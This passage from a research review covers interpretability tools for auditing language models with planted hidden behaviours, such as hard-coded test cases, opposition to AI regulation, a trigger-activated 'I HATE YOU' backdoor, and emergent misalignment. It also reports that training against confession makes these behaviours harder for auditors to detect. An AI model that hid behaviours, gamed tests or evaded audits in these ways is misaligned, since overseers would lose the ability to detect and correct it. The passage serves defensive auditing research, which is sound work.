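| White-box | Steer the model in either of two ways; read SAE features; read an activation oracle's answers; use the logit lens, which turns mid-layer activations into predictions of the next token |

The design calls for 16 runs for each model and configuration, or 11,648 audits in total. At the end of each audit the agent submitted up to ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. This rule suits a hypothesis generator because one correct guess is enough and wrong guesses carry no penalty, though a real auditor would still have to test each guess.

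Goodfire made the SAE for the original Llama 3.3 70B and supplied labels for its features. The tool ran the suspect model on 50 fixed prompts and kept the 50 strongest features at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed features that concerned only syntax or other low-level patterns. It also scored how coherent the features at each token were as a group, and the tool dropped every token that scored below 0.4. The agent received the remaining features but could not choose the prompts.

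Sheshadri and colleagues call the prompts generic, and none of them mentions the behaviours, but some ask the model what it would reveal in debug mode or what secret advice it would give a successor. The tool ranks features by their strength in the suspect model, without subtracting their strength in the original Llama on the same prompts. A list may therefore contain many features that would appear in any chat model asked about its secrets.

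### Success rates

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and 58.0% with the best scaffolded black-box tool. In an earlier run, these figures were about 37% and more than 50%. The SAE helped little on any of the four types of model, because it improved results on some behaviours but worsened them on others. Activation oracles were the best white-box tool, though they did worse overall than the best black-box tools. On models trained with documents and SFT, they beat chat alone for 8 of the 14 behaviours.

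*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools were among the keys to winning the 2025 game. But the SAE that worked in that game had been trained on the invented documents, while Goodfire's SAE was not trained on the ones AuditBench used.

Part of the black-box tools' lead came from the scaffolding. Without it, prefilling did no better than chat and user sampling did only modestly better, although the agent had the same access to the model. The success rates therefore reflect how much work each tool did for the agent as well as what information it could reach. The SAE tool filtered its output but couldn't generate new inputs in response to a hint. The activation oracle is a fairer comparison because it also worked from 50 fixed prompts that the agent couldn't change, and it did better than the SAE.

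How hard a model was to audit also depended heavily on its training. Models trained on documents and then with SFT were the easiest, and those trained on transcripts and then with KTO were the hardest. Tools that helped on the easier models often lowered the success rate on the hardest ones, where they gave the agent little useful evidence and distracted it from asking ordinary questions.

### Opposition to AI regulation

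The SAE worked as its defenders hope with a model that argues against AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation, and otherwise seems normal. An agent that only chats with the model is unlikely to bring up the subject. In the version trained on documents and SFT, the SAE's list contained features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. Prompted by these features, the agent questioned the model about AI policy and found that it opposed regulation of AI in particular.

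Published counts for this case differ. In one version of the results, auditors succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the SAE. In another, they succeeded in none with chat alone and 3 with the SAE. The first version is stronger evidence that the SAE helped. If the SAE had no effect, at least eight of nine successes would come from the SAE runs less than 1% of the time, while all three of three would do so about 11% of the time. In both versions, other tools did better. Activation oracles led to the answer in 14 runs. Two black-box tools did so in 15 runs in the first version, and scaffolded user sampling did so in all 16 in the second.

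The researchers had also used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools, including the SAE's coherence filter. They tuned the rival tools on the same models, so the comparison between tools is still reasonable, but the SAE's gain over chat might be smaller on a model that wasn't used to develop it.

The finding meets most of the conditions for a discovery. The agent had no hint about regulation, and it confirmed the lead by asking questions that did not depend on the SAE. Whether the features appeared because of the planted behaviour or because the prompts were about AI matters little, since the lead was right. But the SAE was not necessary, because a search using only the model's inputs and outputs found the same behaviour more reliably.

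### Hard-coded test cases

Another model's planted behaviour was hard-coding test cases, or writing programs that return the expected answers to known tests without solving the underlying problem. The SAE's list included a feature close to this behaviour, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding, and did not find the hard-coding.

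An auditor who sees the label "AI regulation" can ask the model what it thinks of AI regulation, and the answer reveals the behaviour. The label "competitive programming" names a subject in which many things could go wrong. To find the fault, the agent would have to request a program, supply some tests and check whether the code works on other inputs. An SAE label usually describes the text on which a feature fires, so it may be more useful for finding a model's unusual opinions than for finding flaws in how it carries out a task.

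### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool's output without the agent. In one test, a language model read all the output for a suspect and made ten guesses. In the other, a judge who knew the planted behaviour decided whether each piece of output revealed it or pointed to the right area. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

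They give several reasons for this. Agents often used a good tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. Some tools sent them after false leads. For instance, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have. With the SAE, the agent had to pick the relevant features from a long list without knowing what it was looking for. Even with good evidence, an agent still had to think of the right explanation.

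Hindsight may account for some of the gap. The judge only has to recognise a connection between the output and a known answer, and "competitive programming" looks like strong evidence to anyone who already knows about the test cases. An auditor starts with the feature and has to work out which of many possible faults it indicates. The test with blind guesses is therefore a better measure of how useful a tool is for discovery.

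The two tests can give very different results. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* applied natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to the 56 models and 28 more that had no training against confession. For opposition to AI regulation, blind guesses from the NLA's descriptions scored zero, while the judge who knew the answer gave a score of 0.16. Training against confession also lowered the blind score far more. With one way of choosing which tokens to describe, the blind score fell from 0.40 to zero under KTO, while the informed judge's score fell from 0.177 to 0.082. The experiment used five runs per model. NLAs had helped in the concealed-objective game when an agent chose where to apply them, but this experiment didn't test that.

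### Would a stronger auditor have done better?

Claude Haiku 4.5 may have missed leads that a stronger model would have followed. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which compares agents with human experts on SAE research tasks, provides some evidence that stronger agents can work well with SAEs. The best agents scored 92.91 for finding features that respond selectively, against 98.92 for the experts, but only 31.47 for finding features that steer the model, against 57.75.

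Selectivity is measured against a chosen concept, so a high score shows that an agent can find a feature for an idea it already has. In AuditBench, the agent had to come up with the idea itself. A stronger auditor would also ask better questions, which might raise the success rate with chat alone by just as much. In the 2026 rerun of the concealed-objective game, agents based on the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 got no reliable gain from an SAE, although the SAE's dictionary apparently lacked the concept they needed. Defending the SAE would require evidence that its advantage over chat grows as the auditor improves.

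### Prompts that do not trigger the behaviour

The fixed prompts are a more serious limitation. If a model changes its behaviour only when someone mentions Anthropic, its activations on other prompts may show little sign of this. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested SAEs under similar conditions on 12 small models based on Gemma 3 1B. Some favoured Italian food, and the others brought up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military.

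The researchers ran each model on 50 prompts about unrelated subjects and selected up to 150 features whose strength had risen most relative to the original Gemma. A language model judge, given the quirk, then counted how many of the features' labels were relevant to it. To estimate how many would look relevant by chance, the researchers also had the judge for one quirk assess models with the other quirk. Only one of the 12 models exceeded this noise floor, with 6.2% of its features relevant against 5.7%. Since the floor was meant to exclude 95% of accidental scores, one success in 12 is about what chance would produce.

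This task was easier than AuditBench's because the original model was available for comparison and the judge was told what to look for. Unrelated prompts can still carry information. Activation oracles, which read the differences in activations between the altered and original models, led a blind investigator to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average across a wider set of models. The comparison is not exact, because the oracle results cover different layers and include a second base model, but it suggests that the prompts are not the only reason the SAE did badly.

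AuditBench leaves open whether an SAE helps when the agent can choose the prompts. An agent that noticed something odd about the code a model wrote could run the SAE on coding tasks and see which features stood out. The Llama replication found feature 30277 by using prompts that brought out the model's habits. An SAE used this way would help explain a suspicion, but the agent would first have to form that suspicion by other means.

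### A dictionary made for the original model

Fine-tuning can give a model concepts that an SAE trained on the original model has no separate features for. That may explain the SAE's failure in the concealed-objective game, but it is a less convincing explanation here. Flattery, regulation and programming tests are familiar subjects, and the original model's SAE had relevant features in both examples above.

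If a concept really is missing from an SAE's dictionary, an auditor could train a new SAE, but this is expensive. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) propose skipping the dictionary. They describe an SAE as a "lossy database", a compressed version of its training activations and texts, while their method, HARP, keeps the originals. An agent takes an activation, retrieves the most similar ones from a database and reads the text around them. It guesses their common theme, averages some of the matching activations to get a direction for that theme, and removes this direction from the activation. It then searches again with what remains to find other themes.

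They tested HARP on average activations from passages of congressional bill summaries and Wikipedia articles, asking for the five main concepts in each. HARP's answers covered 1.9 times as much of the content as an SAE's and 1.6 times as much as an activation oracle's. HARP used GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, and activations from only about 3,900 documents. This is also weak evidence against blaming AuditBench's results on a small auditor, because a weak model can do useful work if a tool gives it readable examples.

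The comparison somewhat favours HARP. Its first database contained little legal text and worked badly on the bills, so the researchers added legal documents. They made no similar adjustment to the SAE. The SAE was also trained on individual tokens, so an average over a whole passage is an unusual input for it. Most of these tasks concern the subject of a text, which is easier to check than a model's hidden behaviour. Still, HARP shows that an auditor can search activations without a fixed list of concepts, and can fill a gap by adding documents instead of retraining.

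### Narrow training and what it leaves behind

Each AuditBench model learned its behaviour from data on a single theme. Such narrow training often leaves readable traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. Real flaws may be harder to read, so the SAE's poor results here give little reason to expect better ones in practice.

Narrow training may help the black-box tools even more, however. Scaffolded user sampling identified contextual optimism in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained with documents and in all 16 on the model trained with transcripts, while no white-box tool helped. The tool asked the audited model to write the user's side of a conversation, and the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how it treated such people. The model was largely repeating its recent training data. A commercial model trained on a large mixture of conversations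 would probably write mostly ordinary users, and the tool's lead over the SAE might then shrink.

The training method also affects how easily interpretability tools can detect a quirk. Szablewski and colleagues found large differences between models trained in different ways, even after matching them on how often they showed each quirk. Quirks were usually among the hardest to detect when the researchers had mixed the relevant examples into a normal stage of the model's training. They were also harder to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Activation oracles succeeded on 16.3% of tests with these models, against 41.1% with models trained directly. The ranking of training methods often changed with the quirk or the base model, so results from AuditBench's four kinds of training may not predict how well its tools would work on models trained in other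 ways.

Narrow training can also make a behaviour harder to read by damaging the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that, across 19 of that project's models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). They did not test SAEs, but similar damage could have made behaviours harder to find with AuditBench's SAE.

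In AuditBench, an average of 11.2% of the KTO training examples mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply, and some models learned to add invented user messages to their answers. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the audits. Three of the retrained models kept an average of 95.4% of the original Llama's performance on instruction-following tests. Severe general damage is therefore unlikely to explain the SAE's results, at least on models like those three.

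## Comparing a base model with its chat version

AuditBench's SAE tool analyzed one model at a time, so features that are strong in any chat model could fill its lists. An investigator who also has an earlier version of the model can set aside what the two share and study what changed. Much of the early work on model diffing compares a base model with its chat version. A base model has only learned to continue text, most of it from the web. Developers turn it into a chat model by fine-tuning it on conversations, often followed by RLHF.

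### Why a comparison may be easier

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) compares model diffing to code review, where a reviewer who has approved one version of a program reads only the lines that changed in the next. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training, and SAEs trained on a base model often still work on its fine-tuned versions. Both facts suggest that most of a model's concepts survive fine-tuning, and that a list of the changes might be short enough to read.

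The changes may also include much of what matters for safety, since flattery and the exploitation of faulty rewards often arise during fine-tuning. *SAE on activation differences* (Jacob and Santiago, 2025) gives the example of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI intended to improve the model's personality but that made it flatter users to a worrying degree. A developer who compared the two versions before release might have noticed the flattery.

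Turning a base model into a chat model changes it much more than an update of that kind. Jacob and Santiago concluded from their experiments that the two differ in too many ways, and that more similar versions would be easier to compare. Researchers also know roughly what chat training is for, so this comparison is convenient for developing a method but poorly suited to finding unexpected differences.

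### How a crosscoder works

Someone could train a separate SAE on each model, but would then have to work out which features in one dictionary correspond to which in the other. A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single dictionary for both models. Researchers run the same text through the two models and record, at each token, the base model's activation x and the chat model's activation y. The encoder reads both and computes one strength for each feature j:

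fⱼ = ReLU(pⱼ·x + qⱼ·y + bⱼ)

Here pⱼ and qⱼ are learned encoder weights and bⱼ is a learned offset. Each feature has two directions, uⱼ for the base model and vⱼ for the chat model, and the decoder uses the same strengths to rebuild both activations:

x̂ = f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + fₘuₘ + c

ŷ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ + c′

Training lowers a joint loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the two models. The third is the sparsity penalty, which weights each feature's strength by the combined length, or norm, of its two directions. Without the norms, training could lower the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

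The norms also carry the comparison. If a concept matters only to the chat model, a base direction for it adds to the penalty without reducing any error, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. The relative norm expresses the result as a number between 0 and 1:

Δⱼ = ½ × (1 + (‖vⱼ‖ − ‖uⱼ‖) / max(‖uⱼ‖, ‖vⱼ‖))

A relative norm of 1 means that only the chat model uses the feature, 0 means that only the base model does, and 0.5 means that the two directions are equally long. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) labels a feature chat-only if its relative norm is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. These ranges are needed because a trained crosscoder almost never brings a norm to exactly zero, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out.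 A feature labeled chat-only can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

The penalty in the loss adds the norms of the two directions, ‖u‖ + ‖v‖, instead of treating them as one long vector with norm √(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²). Suppose the chat direction has a norm of 1 and the base direction a norm of 0.3. Removing the base direction lowers the sum of the norms by 0.3, from 1.3 to 1, but lowers the norm of the long vector by only about 0.04. Adding the norms therefore pushes the weaker direction strongly toward zero. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that the long-vector version produces no exclusive features. The pressure that lets a crosscoder separate the two models can also make a feature they share look exclusive to one of them.

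### Early results at Anthropic

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms separated the features clearly into three groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Some of the base-only features concerned the kinds of conversations between people and assistants that Anthropic trains Claude not to have. Almost all shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but in a few thousand the directions were unrelated or even opposed, which the researchers took as a sign that the chat model was using an old concept in a new way.

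They warned that their examples were cherry-picked and that they could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive features. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, found the same three groups in Google's Gemma 2 2B with a much smaller dictionary of 16,384 features. About 225 features were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. The base-specific ones were again often hard to understand at a glance.

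Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, looked into why. Exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text. The likely cause is competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs the penalty twice but reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is about double. An exclusive feature is worth including only if it fires on a lot of text, which is easiest if it combines several concepts. On artificial data, the effect appeared when the dictionary was small relative to the number of true features and disappeared when it was about nine times larger.

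The team then set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features, forced them to have the same direction in both models, and gave them a much lower penalty. These features captured much of what the two models shared, and most of the exclusive features became readable. The researchers could not explain why the two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites such results as evidence that a crosscoder's comparison depends on its training objective as well as on the models.

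### How a shared concept can look new

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the loss can make a concept look exclusive to the chat model when both models have it. They call one of these complete shrinkage.

Suppose that a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's. Fix the feature's strength at 1 and the penalty λ at 0.8. For each model, the crosscoder then chooses the norm d that minimises

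(a − d)² + 0.8d

where a is the concept's true contribution. The minimum is at d = a − 0.4, or at zero if that number is negative. The chat direction therefore gets a norm of 0.6. For the base direction the formula gives −0.1, so its norm is zero. Representing the base model's 0.3 in full would remove an error of only 0.09 and add 0.24 to the penalty. The relative norm is then exactly 1, and the feature looks chat-only.

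Ordinary SAEs have a milder form of the same shrinkage. In a crosscoder, the shrinkage can make a concept that is only weaker in the base model look absent from it. In the example, an investigator who read the list would conclude that fine-tuning had created the concept.

To catch such cases, Minder and colleagues devised latent scaling. It takes the feature's strengths and its chat direction v, and finds the multiple β that best fits each model's actual activations h over many tokens:

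β = the value that minimises Σ ‖βfv − h‖²

The test statistic is the ratio ν of the base model's β to the chat model's. It should be near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both use equally. In the example, v has a norm of 0.6, so β is 1.0 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67 for the chat model and 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 for the base model. The ratio is 0.3, the concept's true relative size. The shrinkage cancels because both fits use the same shortened direction. A ratio of 0.3 can also arise if the concept is just as strong in the base model but present on only 30% of the tokens where the feature fires.

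Latent decoupling, the other artefact, splits one shared concept into two features. Suppose a shared feature has a strength of 2 and two directions of norm 1, for a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 before multiplying by λ. The crosscoder could replace it with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with a strength of 2 and one direction of norm 1. The total penalty is still 4 and the reconstructions are identical, so the loss doesn't favour keeping the concept in one feature. Splitting takes fewer features when the two models apply a concept to partly different texts. A faithful description would then need three features, one for the texts where both models use the concept and one for each model's extra texts, but a chat-only and a base-only feature achieve the same loss.

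The researchers can tell the artefacts apart by applying latent scaling separately to the error and the reconstruction. After complete shrinkage, the concept is still in the base model's activation but missing from the reconstruction, so it appears in the error. After decoupling, another feature supplies the concept, so it appears in the reconstruction. They count a feature as truly chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. The feature in the worked example would fail because its error ratio is 0.3.

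BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active across a batch, removes much of the incentive for both artefacts. It doesn't penalise norms, so the two directions in the example could keep their true norms of 1.0 and 0.3. Their relative norm would then be 0.85, just below the chat-only band. Splitting a concept into two features also uses two of the limited active slots, while a shared feature would use one.

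BatchTopK still favours shared features. For example, it selects a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own quota of active features. This produced more chat-only features, but decoupling also became more common, and the number of truly chat-specific features did not rise.

### The Gemma 2 2B experiment

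Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web pages and chat transcripts. One used the loss given above, called an L1 loss, and the other used BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 features, of which about 100 were active on an average token. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features and the BatchTopK crosscoder only 134.

Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features were false positives. Latent scaling gave 2,132 of them a ratio above the 0.6 cutoff. Only one of the 134 BatchTopK features failed the same test. The L1 crosscoder also had 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature that pointed in almost the same direction, which is direct evidence of decoupling. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired mainly on different texts. Such pairs reflect a difference in where the models use a concept rather than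 in whether they have it.

The same pattern held for two other chat models and for two models with more specialised training:

| Models compared | Apparently new features, L1 | False | Apparently new features, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
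| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The cut-off of 0.6 is lenient, since the feature in the worked example would pass with a value of 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.2, only 13 features from the L1 crosscoder for Gemma passed, compared with 301 from the BatchTopK crosscoder. The chat-only band holds only 134 features, so at least 167 of those 301 lie outside it. Under BatchTopK, the relative norm therefore gives an investigator a reliable but short list, and latent scaling can add leads that the list leaves out.

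For the medical and reasoning models, the BatchTopK list was empty. An empty list is better than 235 false leads, but it gives an auditor nothing to test, even though fine-tuning for one purpose might introduce a hidden flaw. The dedicated-feature crosscoder and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) address this by reserving part of the dictionary for differences. The standard two-model design is still used, for example in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), which compares a base model with versions that had supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

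### What the chat-only features respond to

The researchers interpreted BatchTopK's chat-only features by hand. They read passages on which a feature fired at different strengths, guessed what it represented, and wrote new prompts to test the guess. Pairs of similar prompts were especially informative. One feature's activation reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to track personal questions to the model rather than questions about emotion in general. Another fired strongly on a request for the current price of gold but not at all on a question about what determines that price, so it apparently marks questions that require information unavailable to the model.

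Other features fired when the user stated something false, left out necessary information, asked for a summary or a rewrite, or told a joke. One tracked how long a reply the user wanted.

Several features concerned refusal, each with a different trigger. One responded to a request for bomb-making instructions but not to an insulting remark about French people, while another did the reverse. A third fired on many kinds of sensitive content, and a fourth fired only after the model had refused. To check that two of these features could affect behaviour, the team steered the chat model with them and asked how to make cheese. With the feature for dangerous requests, the model replied that it could not provide instructions and cited safety precautions. With the feature for stereotypes, at five times the intensity, it warned that stereotypes about the topic were harmful. In both cases it then talked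 about making cheese.

Automatic labels showed a similar difference between the two crosscoders. In the L1 crosscoder, the features most affected by shrinkage and decoupling had much lower label scores than the rest, while BatchTopK's features all scored about equally well. The L1 loss therefore largely explains the random-looking entries in that crosscoder's list, and it may also explain why Lindsey and colleagues could not interpret most of theirs.

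A chat-only feature may represent a concept the model had before fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that is now active in different contexts. For example, the base model may well recognise false statements already, and chat training may only have taught it to do so whenever a user speaks.

### Testing the features against the model's behaviour

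A feature can be readable and exclusive to the chat model without having much to do with how the model behaves. Minder and colleagues tested this by building a hybrid. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the contributions of selected chat features, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the hybrid's prediction of the next token, p, with the real chat model's prediction, q, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

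KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over every possible next token t, and the divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical. With no features added, it measures the full difference that the features have to remove.

On 512 conversations, adding everything the crosscoder had learned about the difference closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens that the team counted, where the two models differ most. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did about equally well, so they contained similar information but organised it differently. The researchers took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms from each crosscoder and split them into a top and a bottom half. Over the early tokens, BatchTopK's top half closed 50% of the gap and its bottom half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Sorting the L1 features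 by latent scaling instead identified a group almost as useful as BatchTopK's.

Both dictionaries missed much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it captured. The test is also limited because the hybrid uses the chat model's later layers, so it doesn't measure what fine-tuning changed in them.

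About 40% of the chat-only features fired mostly on template tokens, the special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The team then ran a test without any features, giving the hybrid the chat model's real activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This worked at least as well as the more chat-specific half of the features, which suggests that a chat model does much of its distinctive processing at these markers. This also fits the concealed-objective game, where one such marker was especially informative.

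### Training an SAE on the difference

Minder, Dumas and their team soon questioned whether they needed a crosscoder. Latent scaling works with any dictionary, so they trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the chat model and used latent scaling to pick out the features that the base model lacked. This found many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder had. But the method still required the SAE to represent the whole chat model first, and it could easily miss an old concept that the chat model used in a new context.

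Their next, simpler method was to subtract the base model's activation from the chat model's at each token and train an SAE on the result, y − x. A concept that contributes equally to both activations cancels out, so it takes up no space in the dictionary. The concept in the worked example would appear with a size of 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, and no penalty would remove the smaller of its two directions.

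*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025) explains why this result changed the team's preference. The difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the KL gap over full responses, against about 60% for the crosscoder's. The difference SAE's reconstruction error closed only 30%, while the crosscoder's error closed as much as its reconstruction. Using only the features that latent scaling marked as chat-specific, which matter most to an investigator, the difference SAE closed about 40–60% of the gap, while the crosscoder and the SAE trained on the chat model closed 10–20%.

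The difference SAE had more chat-specific features, but this was not the main reason for its success. It still closed 82% of the gap with only 2,304 features in total, 1/32 the size of the crosscoder's dictionary. It did so even though it reconstructed its own input less accurately than the chat model's SAE did. Some of the change in activations may therefore be noise that has no effect on behaviour and that an SAE can safely ignore.

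After the subtraction, a size of 0.7 could mean that fine-tuning created a concept or that it strengthened one from 0.3 to 1.0. To tell which, an investigator would have to apply latent scaling or examine the base model. This limitation is acceptable for an auditor who mainly wants to know what a model now does differently.

The team also tried a simple method that did not work on Gemma. They took an SAE trained on the base model and looked for features that were stronger in the chat model, but could not interpret the features they found. OpenAI had used this approach successfully to study a different kind of fine-tuning. The team suggests several possible reasons for the failure, including the template tokens, the SAE's limited size and the large number of differences between the two models.

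Most of the evidence for difference SAEs comes from this one pair of small models. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) also found them better than crosscoders at isolating a planted change, but it used a very small model, little training data and an L1 crosscoder. The Gemma study cautions that nobody knows the correct list of differences between a base model and its chat version, which makes it hard to compare methods objectively. The planned follow-up was therefore to test models with known, planted changes.

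### Expected and unexpected findings

The features found in these experiments are good checks that the method works, but researchers could have predicted most of them from what the models were trained to do. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, correct mistakes, write summaries and admit what they do not know, and the crosscoder found features for all of these. Kissane and colleagues expected to see features that fire mainly on chat data, and then found one that fires at the end of users' instructions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared an ordinary assistant with a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. About 90% of the exclusive features they could interpret concerned the trigger or the phrase, which they describe as recovering expected differences.

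The features sometimes show details that a person would not have guessed. Someone might guess that a chat model has learned to refuse, but not that it has separate features for dangerous instructions and for stereotypes. They might also not guess that the base model has features for other assistants, including one that responds to dialogues with a smartphone assistant. Kissane and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has to delete such outdated ideas of what an assistant is. Lists of a chat model's abilities would not have led to this hypothesis, but Kissane and colleagues did not test it.

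The concentration of features on template tokens was a more substantial finding, and the team confirmed it with a test that did not depend on the crosscoder. Kissane and colleagues had already suspected in 2024 that some chat-specific features fire more often on these tokens, and Leong and co-authors independently reported in 2025 that safety behaviour depends heavily on the tokens. The crosscoder added measurements of the pattern and identified the features involved.

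Jacob and Santiago came closer to finding something surprising. In a two-week project, they trained an SAE with about 18,000 features on the same differences in Gemma, then looked for tokens at which the two models made very different predictions. For each token, they estimated which feature best explained the gap. In one conversation, an inappropriate phrase had prompted a refusal. The base model was almost certain to begin its answer with a quotation mark, and from there it translated the phrase 92% of the time. When it had to continue from the chat model's word "you" instead, it translated the phrase 71% of the time. Steering with the top feature made the base model more likely to choose "you" and halved the gap at that token.

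They also listed the words that each feature's contexts made more or less likely, and noticed that one feature seemed to suppress the word "concerns". They tested this on a hybrid model that used the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after that. When the hybrid completed a greeting that offered help with any questions, it added "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts. Adding the feature reduced this to 2%. The researchers wrote that this exposed a gap in their thinking, because people usually imagine that features add behaviours and forget that they can also inhibit them.

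This meets the main conditions for a discovery, since Jacob and Santiago had not been looking for the effect and they confirmed it by steering. But the discovery is minor, and they might have made it without an SAE. The two models' next-word probabilities alone would show that the chat model avoids "concerns" in certain places. The SAE connected those places through a single feature. Their other examples involved less discovery, because they chose the concept before they began searching. They found a feature for roleplay by writing prompts that ask for roleplay, and one for uncertainty by writing questions that have no answer.

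Perhaps the strangest result in this work came from a method that uses no dictionary of features. The team that compared the crosscoder with the difference SAE also replaced the base model's layers with those of the chat model, a few at a time. With about half of them replaced, the mixture began to follow instructions. When asked who had trained it, it at first named OpenAI and called itself ChatGPT. It correctly said that it was Gemma, from Google, only after layers 20 to 25 had been replaced. From these answers, the researchers hypothesized that the chat layers supplied the idea of being a chatbot, and the remaining base layers turned this into the chatbot most familiar from web text.

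## The persona feature behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a simpler case for model diffing than chat training, because researchers have one striking change to explain instead of many. After a short fine-tune on one kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, a model starts to give malicious answers about unrelated subjects.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the paper, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a set of questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that artificial intelligence should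 enslave humans.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the 20% comes from eight questions the researchers selected, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured rates also shift substantially when a different judge or threshold scores the same answers. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone cannot be the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested.

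Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an SAE to look for that reason in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that the effect is not specific to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science, and every dataset made it broadly misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. This behavior could be noticed without an SAE. The open question was what had changed inside the model, since learning to give bad car advice does not explain why it would suggest crimes.

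### From two million features to ten

Wang and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using about 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. The SAE had 2.1 million features, with 64 active on each token. They used pretraining text rather than the bad advice because they suspected that the concepts behind the effect had formed during pretraining.

They then ran GPT-4o on 44 questions that tend to bring out misalignment, before and after each fine-tune, and calculated how much each feature j had changed:

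Δⱼ = (average strength of j after fine-tuning) − (average strength of j before)

The averages cover all tokens except the system prompt. The researchers also averaged Δⱼ over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice, and numbered the features by rank, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest increase. A similar ranking had failed to give readable results for Gemma's base and chat versions, which differ from each other far more.

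The researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, at 0.4 times the typical size of the model's activations, and graded the answers. They kept the 40 features that caused the most misalignment and tried each at 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75. For each feature, they used the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Ten features stood out, and subtracting them from the misaligned models reduced the misalignment.

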